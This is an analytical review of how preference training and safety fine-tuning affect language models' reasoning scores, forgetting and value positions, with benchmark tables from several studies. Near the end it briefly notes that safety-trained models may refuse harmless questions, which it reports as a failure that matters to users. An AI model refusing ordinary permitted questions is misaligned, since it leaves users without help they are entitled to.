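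In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) give stronger evidence that distance matters. They trained a small network to tell even digits from odd ones and measured how much it forgot about classifying pictures of clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so the network could solve the task in many ways. They tested how well different measures of change predicted forgetting across training runs. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in forgetting that each measure accounted for.

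| Measure of change | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, averaged over the original model's outputs | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, averaged over the trained model's outputs | 0.93 |
| Total variation, half the sum of absolute differences in probability | 0.80 |
| Euclidean distance between the output distributions | 0.56 |
| Change in weights, three measures | 0.34–0.58 |
| Change in hidden activations, two measures | 0.52–0.55 |

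The choice of distance matters, and the measures did not include raw logit distance. Mao and colleagues' log-likelihood shift is closest to the second row, but it uses one greedy answer per question instead of an average over possible answers.

Shenfeld and colleagues also chose training labels that solved the digit task with the smallest possible KL divergence. Supervised fine-tuning on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that the divergence affects forgetting and is not just correlated with it. For language models, the first measure in the table had an $R^2$ of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates.

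They tested a loss based on SimPO on science questions with Qwen 2.5 3B. It moved the model further than GRPO did for the same accuracy, and its trade-off between learning and forgetting resembled that of supervised fine-tuning. Training GRPO without its wrong answers made little difference, so they conclude that fresh samples from the model matter more than whether a loss uses negative examples. Their version of SimPO omitted the division by length, so the result is only weak evidence about the exact loss that Mao and colleagues measured.

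The link between a model's distance from its starting point and how much it forgets may not be general. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic. They too found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but KL divergence from the starting model did not always predict how much a model forgot. Removing GRPO's KL penalty also made little difference in most cases. Distance could still play a role despite that second result, because training on a model's own samples can keep it close to its starting point without a penalty.

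## The trade-off between preferred answers and reasoning

Preference training can improve a model's answers in the eyes of a judge while making the model worse at arithmetic or programming. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax, or the safety tax when the training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. *SAVeR²* defines it as the drop in a model's reasoning score. If the score is $J_0$ before training and $J$ afterwards,

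$$\text{tax} = \max(0,\; J_0 - J).$$

A model whose score falls from 60% to 55% has a loss of 5 points, and a rise to 62% counts as zero loss. The loss depends on which tests are used, because a model can improve on one and get worse on another.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the trade-off more broadly, as a loss of some general ability that safety training "inevitably" causes. It cites Lin and colleagues, who found that RLHF weakened translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The best remedy they tried was model merging, which combines the weights of different models. Later results suggest that some loss is common but not inevitable.

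### Chat and reasoning scores

Mao and colleagues compared BNF with six other methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and with two on Gemma-2-9B-it. They trained the BNF models themselves and used Meng and colleagues' released models and settings for the rest. The table shows the results for Llama. The last column, which isn't in the paper, is the unweighted average of the four reasoning scores.

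| Method | WildBench | Arena-Hard, length-corrected | GSM8K | MATH | CRUX | MMLU-Redux | Reasoning average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 29.2 | 33.9% | 78.5% | 6.8% | 38.1% | 62.4% | 46.5% |
| KTO | 34.7 | 45.4% | 78.8% | 10.0% | 38.9% | 63.7% | 47.9% |
| CPO | 34.1 | 44.6% | 79.2% | 9.3% | 38.7% | 63.5% | 47.7% |
| IPO | 36.1 | 50.1% | 79.9% | 9.2% | 39.2% | 59.8% | 47.0% |
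| BNF | 37.5 | 54.8% | 77.0% | 9.3% | 35.4% | 61.4% | 45.8% |
| SLiC-HF | 33.2 | 49.1% | 66.6% | 8.3% | 33.9% | 61.4% | 42.6% |
| DPO | 39.5 | 60.4% | 70.5% | 8.5% | 31.8% | 56.4% | 41.8% |
| SimPO | 37.2 | 52.2% | 56.6% | 6.0% | 32.6% | 55.0% | 37.6% |

KTO, CPO and IPO do not lower the average score across the four tests. BNF lowers it by 0.7 points, DPO by 4.7 and SimPO by 8.9. More than half of SimPO's loss comes from GSM8K, where its accuracy fell by almost 22 points. Every method except SimPO improved on the hardest mathematics problems, including DPO, which got worse on the other three tests. GSM8K has 1,319 questions, so a score near 78% has a standard error of about 1.1 points. BNF's 1.5-point drop on that test could be due to chance, but the drops for DPO and SimPO are too large to be explained that way.

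Methods that score higher on chat mostly score lower on reasoning. DPO, BNF and SimPO have the three highest WildBench scores, but all three have lower average reasoning scores than IPO, KTO and CPO. SLiC-HF is an exception, with the lowest WildBench score of any trained model and a substantial loss in reasoning.

The other two starting models show a much smaller tax.

| Starting model and method | WildBench | Arena-Hard, length-corrected | GSM8K | Reasoning average |
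|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, no preference training | 25.6 | 19.2% | 42.7% | 31.2% |
| SLiC-HF | 31.2 | 28.9% | 43.6% | 30.7% |
| CPO | 29.9 | 28.1% | 42.3% | 30.6% |
| KTO | 30.2 | 27.8% | 42.6% | 30.4% |
| BNF | 31.1 | 35.2% | 39.7% | 30.4% |
| DPO | 29.7 | 29.8% | 42.2% | 30.2% |
| IPO | 26.9 | 25.4% | 35.8% | 29.6% |
| SimPO | 32.0 | 36.0% | 33.7% | 27.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, no preference training | 42.7 | 54.9% | 87.9% | 56.3% |
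| BNF | 53.2 | 77.5% | 88.0% | 57.0% |
| DPO | 53.2 | 77.3% | 88.5% | 56.5% |
| SimPO | 53.3 | 72.6% | 87.7% | 55.0% |

The loss in reasoning almost disappears on Gemma. DPO raised the Arena-Hard win rate by 22 points without lowering the reasoning average, so a large gain in chat doesn't have to weaken reasoning. The experiment doesn't show why Gemma differs from Llama.

### Whether BNF pays the lowest tax

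Mao and colleagues conclude from average ranks that BNF "pays the lowest alignment tax". For each starting model, they rank the methods on eight scores, four from the chat tests and four from the reasoning tests, and average the ranks.

On Llama, BNF ranks 2, 2, 2 and 3 on the chat scores and 5, 2, 5 and 4 on the reasoning scores. Its average rank across all eight scores is 3.13, the best of any method. But its average rank on reasoning alone is 4.0, behind KTO at 1.75, CPO at 2.25 and IPO at 3.0. BNF leads overall because of its chat scores, which don't reflect a loss in reasoning.

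Ranks also don't show how large a difference is. On GSM8K, adjacent ranks are 0.3 points apart for KTO (78.8%) and the starting model (78.5%), but 10 points apart for SLiC-HF (66.6%) and SimPO (56.6%).

Judged by the drop in average reasoning, BNF does best only on Gemma. On Mistral it loses 0.8 points, about the same as KTO and slightly more than SLiC-HF and CPO, but these differences are too small to mean much. On Llama, three methods show no drop.

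The results better support a weaker claim, that BNF combines high chat scores with a small loss in reasoning. On Llama, it has higher chat scores and a smaller reasoning loss than SimPO. DPO scores 2 points higher than BNF on WildBench but averages 4 points lower on reasoning, so a developer building a chat assistant might reasonably prefer DPO.

### Moving along the trade-off

These comparisons use one trained model per method, but a method's balance can change with the learning rate. Mao and colleagues trained Llama with BNF at three rates. The last row of the table comes from their masking experiment, in which they removed one response from every pair.

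| Training | WildBench | Arena-Hard, length-corrected | GSM8K | CRUX | Reasoning average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2 | 33.9% | 78.5% | 38.1% | 46.5% |
| All pairs, 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 35.9 | 51.6% | 78.4% | 38.0% | 47.0% |
| All pairs, 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 36.8 | 52.3% | 77.6% | 37.4% | 46.5% |
| All pairs, 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 37.5 | 54.8% | 77.0% | 35.4% | 45.9% |
| No pairs, half the responses | 36.0 | 49.3% | 80.1% | 35.6% | 46.8% |

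The average at the highest rate differs slightly from the one in the main table because the paper gives two MMLU-Redux scores for the same settings.

At the lowest rate, BNF achieved about 80% of its full gain on the chat benchmark WildBench without lowering the reasoning average. Raising the rate by half added 1.6 points on WildBench but lowered the reasoning average by 1.1 points.

Mao and colleagues used the highest of these learning rates in their main comparison. With the lowest, BNF would have looked almost identical to IPO, which scored 36.1 on WildBench and averaged 47.0% on reasoning. A method's apparent loss in reasoning depends partly on how strongly its developers optimized for chat scores. A fairer comparison would train each method at several learning rates and compare reasoning at equal chat scores. Nobody has published such a comparison for DPO and SimPO on these tests, so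 their large losses in reasoning may partly reflect the training settings.

The sweep also suggests that GSM8K accuracy may have risen in the masking experiment because the unpaired run had half as many updates. Mao and colleagues instead attribute the rise to the absence of pairs, which they say prevents overfitting. Training on all the pairs at the lowest rate gave nearly the same result as the unpaired run, with 35.9 on WildBench against 36.0 and a reasoning average of 47.0% against 46.8%. The unpaired run did better on GSM8K and worse on CRUX.

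Both runs probably left the model closer to its starting point, which may explain much of the benefit credited to unpaired data. The evidence is indirect, because Mao and colleagues didn't measure log-likelihood shifts for either run. A run on all the pairs with half as many updates would be a better test.

### Possible causes of the loss

Distance from the starting model is a good explanation for the learning-rate sweep results, since the loss and the data stayed the same. It would also help explain why merging works, if the merge includes the original weights, which would move the model partway back toward them. It explains the comparison between methods less well, because BNF shifted log-likelihoods less than IPO did but gave slightly worse reasoning results.

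Mao and colleagues, following Lin and colleagues, blame the decline in reasoning on overfitting to preference data, but "forgetting" describes it better. An overfitted model normally does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same kind. In the sweep, scores on new chat prompts kept rising while reasoning scores fell, so the models had learned something general about chat.

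A change in answer style could also lower a score without removing any ability. A model that learns to give brief answers might skip the working needed to get a sum right. On Llama, SLiC-HF's WildBench answers were 22% shorter than the starting model's and SimPO's were 15% shorter, while those of KTO and IPO were less than 8% shorter. But BNF's answers were also 15% shorter, and its reasoning scores hardly fell. On Mistral, SimPO and IPO had the largest losses, yet their answers were longer than the starting model's. Length alone therefore doesn't predict the loss in reasoning, although these figures are for chat answers, and the length of solutions to mathematics problems may have changed differently.

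Mao and colleagues attribute DPO's collapse on MetaMath to near-identical pairs. That cause is less likely here because the main comparison used general prompts, and few of its pairs should differ by only one token.

Preference training may hurt reasoning partly because it lowers the likelihood of good responses. Llama kept its reasoning ability when trained with CPO, which has an extra term that counters this drop, but not when trained with DPO. However, CPO improved chat much less than DPO did. SLiC-HF has a similar term and still lowered the GSM8K score by 12 points, so the term doesn't reliably protect reasoning.

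### What the chat scores measure

Mao and colleagues describe the trade-off as one between reasoning and "value alignment", but their chat scores are based on another model's judgments of answer quality. The scores don't directly test whether a model has become fairer or more honest, or whether its answers match anyone's moral views.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked when models' positions on contested topics changed during training, which is closer to measuring values. The researchers asked models 550 questions on 11 such topics, including immigration and abortion, and sampled five answers to each. They used GPT-4o to estimate the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic, and repeated this throughout training.

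Supervised fine-tuning on WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, raised Llama-3-3B's average probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, instead raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts match the datasets, as 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

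Preference training on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human judgements, usually changed these positions less. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the chosen and rejected responses, which in most pairs took nearly the same position and differed in length, tone or writing style. Mao and colleagues also used prompts from UltraFeedback in their experiments, but generated new responses.

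Calling these changes "minimal" understates them. Training with SimPO on UltraFeedback raised support for immigration by 0.18 and for action on climate change by 0.27. The increase for immigration is slightly larger than the shift from fine-tuning on Alpaca.

To find out whether the data or the losses limited the change, Bhatia and colleagues had a larger model answer 9,453 prompts twice, once supporting a value and once opposing it, and paired the answers. When the supportive answers were chosen, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53. When the labels were reversed, it raised opposition by 0.46. SimPO raised support by only 0.15 in the first case, and PPO had little effect.

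Preference training can therefore change a model's values if the paired answers differ in values. The ranking of the methods is less certain, because DPO's learning rate was 20 times that of SimPO and PPO. Bhatia and colleagues attribute SimPO's modest effect to its target margin, but they found that changing the margin made little difference, so the learning rate is at least as plausible an explanation.

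Two other studies find limits to what preference training changes. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2026) applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and got results close to those of the production models on a range of safety tests. The researchers limit their conclusion to Gemini.

*Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied how language models balance honesty and kindness. In one scenario, a speaker thinks a friend's cake deserves one star and must decide what to say. The researchers used the models' choices to estimate how much weight each model gave to being informative, being kind and appearing to be both. They tracked these weights through eight training runs, which combined two starting models, two preference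 datasets and either DPO or PPO. The weights shifted most in the first quarter of training, but the starting model seemed to matter more than the dataset or the method.

These shifts do not necessarily conflict with the results of Bhatia and colleagues, because tact is partly a matter of tone, and ordinary preference pairs do differ in tone. A model can learn to soften a criticism without changing its position on immigration.

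Llama therefore lost reasoning ability (the alignment tax) and mostly gained answers that automated judges rate more highly. Mao and colleagues' tests provide no evidence that its values improved.

### Preference training that improves reasoning

Pairs can also contrast good and bad reasoning. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) is one of the papers that apply preference training to mathematics, typically by preferring a solution with the right answer to one with a wrong answer. This training is meant to raise the scores that chat training sometimes lowers.

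In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied what models learn from such pairs. They trained Nemotron-8B, a model that already reasoned well, on mathematics problems and also tested it on science and programming. In one experiment, the 7-billion-parameter model from the weaker s1 family generated every chosen response, the 3-billion-parameter model from the same family generated every rejected one, and nobody checked the answers.

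DPO on these pairs improved Nemotron-8B's mathematics about as much as DPO on checked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. Supervised fine-tuning on only the chosen responses from these pairs made Nemotron-8B worse, because it learned to imitate a weaker model. That model solved 80% of a set of 500 competition problems, while Nemotron-8B solved 91%. DPO could instead learn from the difference between two weak models' responses, so much of what they had in common, including their style and shared mistakes, presumably cancelled out.

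Lee and colleagues found that training a model on preference pairs improved its mathematics even when the preferred answers were wrong. They paired Nemotron-4B's solutions to 3,500 problems in every combination of right and wrong answers. The starting model averaged about 71.1% on mathematics. Training it to prefer right answers to wrong ones raised this to 73.0%, and training it to prefer one wrong answer to another raised it to 71.9%. Training it to prefer wrong answers to right ones also raised it slightly.

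Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning, not in the final answer. The small gains could also come from how they selected checkpoints. They kept the best-performing checkpoint from each run, and if they chose it using the same tests that measured the gains, even useless training could appear to help slightly.

A separate experiment provides evidence for the role of reasoning quality. It used pairs of solutions from the 32-billion- and 3-billion-parameter s1 models. Another model rated each solution on five qualities, including whether each step followed from the one before. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps in quality worked about as well as training on all 16,500. Selecting pairs by the coherence of the steps gave the most consistent results.

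The benefits also extend beyond mathematics. Lee and colleagues kept the rejected responses from the smallest s1 model and took the chosen ones from increasingly capable models. The gains in mathematics barely changed, but performance on science and programming rose steadily. DPO can therefore improve reasoning outside its training data when the two responses in each pair differ in reasoning quality, so the alignment tax is not a general property of preference losses.

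In preliminary tests, DPO consistently beat KTO, which learns from single labels, so Lee and colleagues used DPO for the remaining experiments. They ran both methods at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸, which may have put KTO at a disadvantage because it usually needs a higher rate than DPO. That rate is only an eighth of the lowest one in the BNF sweep, and such small steps may have helped protect the model's other abilities.

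### Safety training of reasoning models

Supervised fine-tuning on safety data can weaken reasoning more than any of the preference losses above. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, for five passes over 1,000 safety examples from either SafeChain or DirectRefusal. SafeChain examples contain long reasoning before a safe answer, while DirectRefusal examples all contain the same short reasoning followed by a refusal. The reasoning column averages scores on two mathematics tests and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

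| Model | Reasoning average | Harmful answers to dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but also removed the entire gain from reasoning training. SafeChain removed much less of that gain, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the requests.

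A model can lose reasoning accuracy without becoming safer. When Huang and colleagues trained another reasoning model, LIMO-32B, on SafeChain, its GPQA score fell by 8 points and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. A third model, which had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, lost only 1 point on GPQA after the same training. SafeChain's examples came from a closely related DeepSeek model, so Huang and colleagues suggest that training on familiar text harms reasoning less.

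Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* by having the model rewrite the safety data in its own words before training. When a rewrite was too long or commented on the instructions, they used the original text instead. The starting model, s1.1-7B, averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and answered 38.3% of dangerous requests safely.

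| Safety dataset | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten text | Safe answers, original text | Safe answers, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewriting recovered much of the lost reasoning ability on two datasets and a little on the third, with almost no loss of safety. Xie and colleagues also found that models lost more reasoning ability when training shifted their outputs further from the original distribution, which supports the distance explanation.

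Familiar wording may not be the only reason for the improvement. DirectRefusal repeats one short piece of reasoning in every example, which could teach a model to answer any question without reasoning first. Rewriting probably makes the reasoning more varied. An experiment that varied the wording but kept the reasoning equally short would help separate the two effects.

Some of the measured loss may not be a loss of reasoning ability. MMLU-Pro, one of the four tests, usually offers ten possible answers, so guessing should score about 10%. After training on the original R1-ACT data, the model scored 4.3%. A model that had only become worse at reasoning should still do about as well as guessing, which suggests that many responses contained no usable answer, perhaps because the model refused harmless questions or reached the 5,000-token limit before finishing. Such failures matter to users,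 but they may be easier to fix than a real loss of ability.

*ThinkSafe* (2026) also steers a model towards refusal, then trains it on the safety reasoning it writes. On Qwen3-0.6B, a very small reasoning model, this improved safety more than GRPO did, with similar reasoning ability and in much less time. According to the paper, KL divergence from the target data doesn't by itself determine how well the trained model performs.
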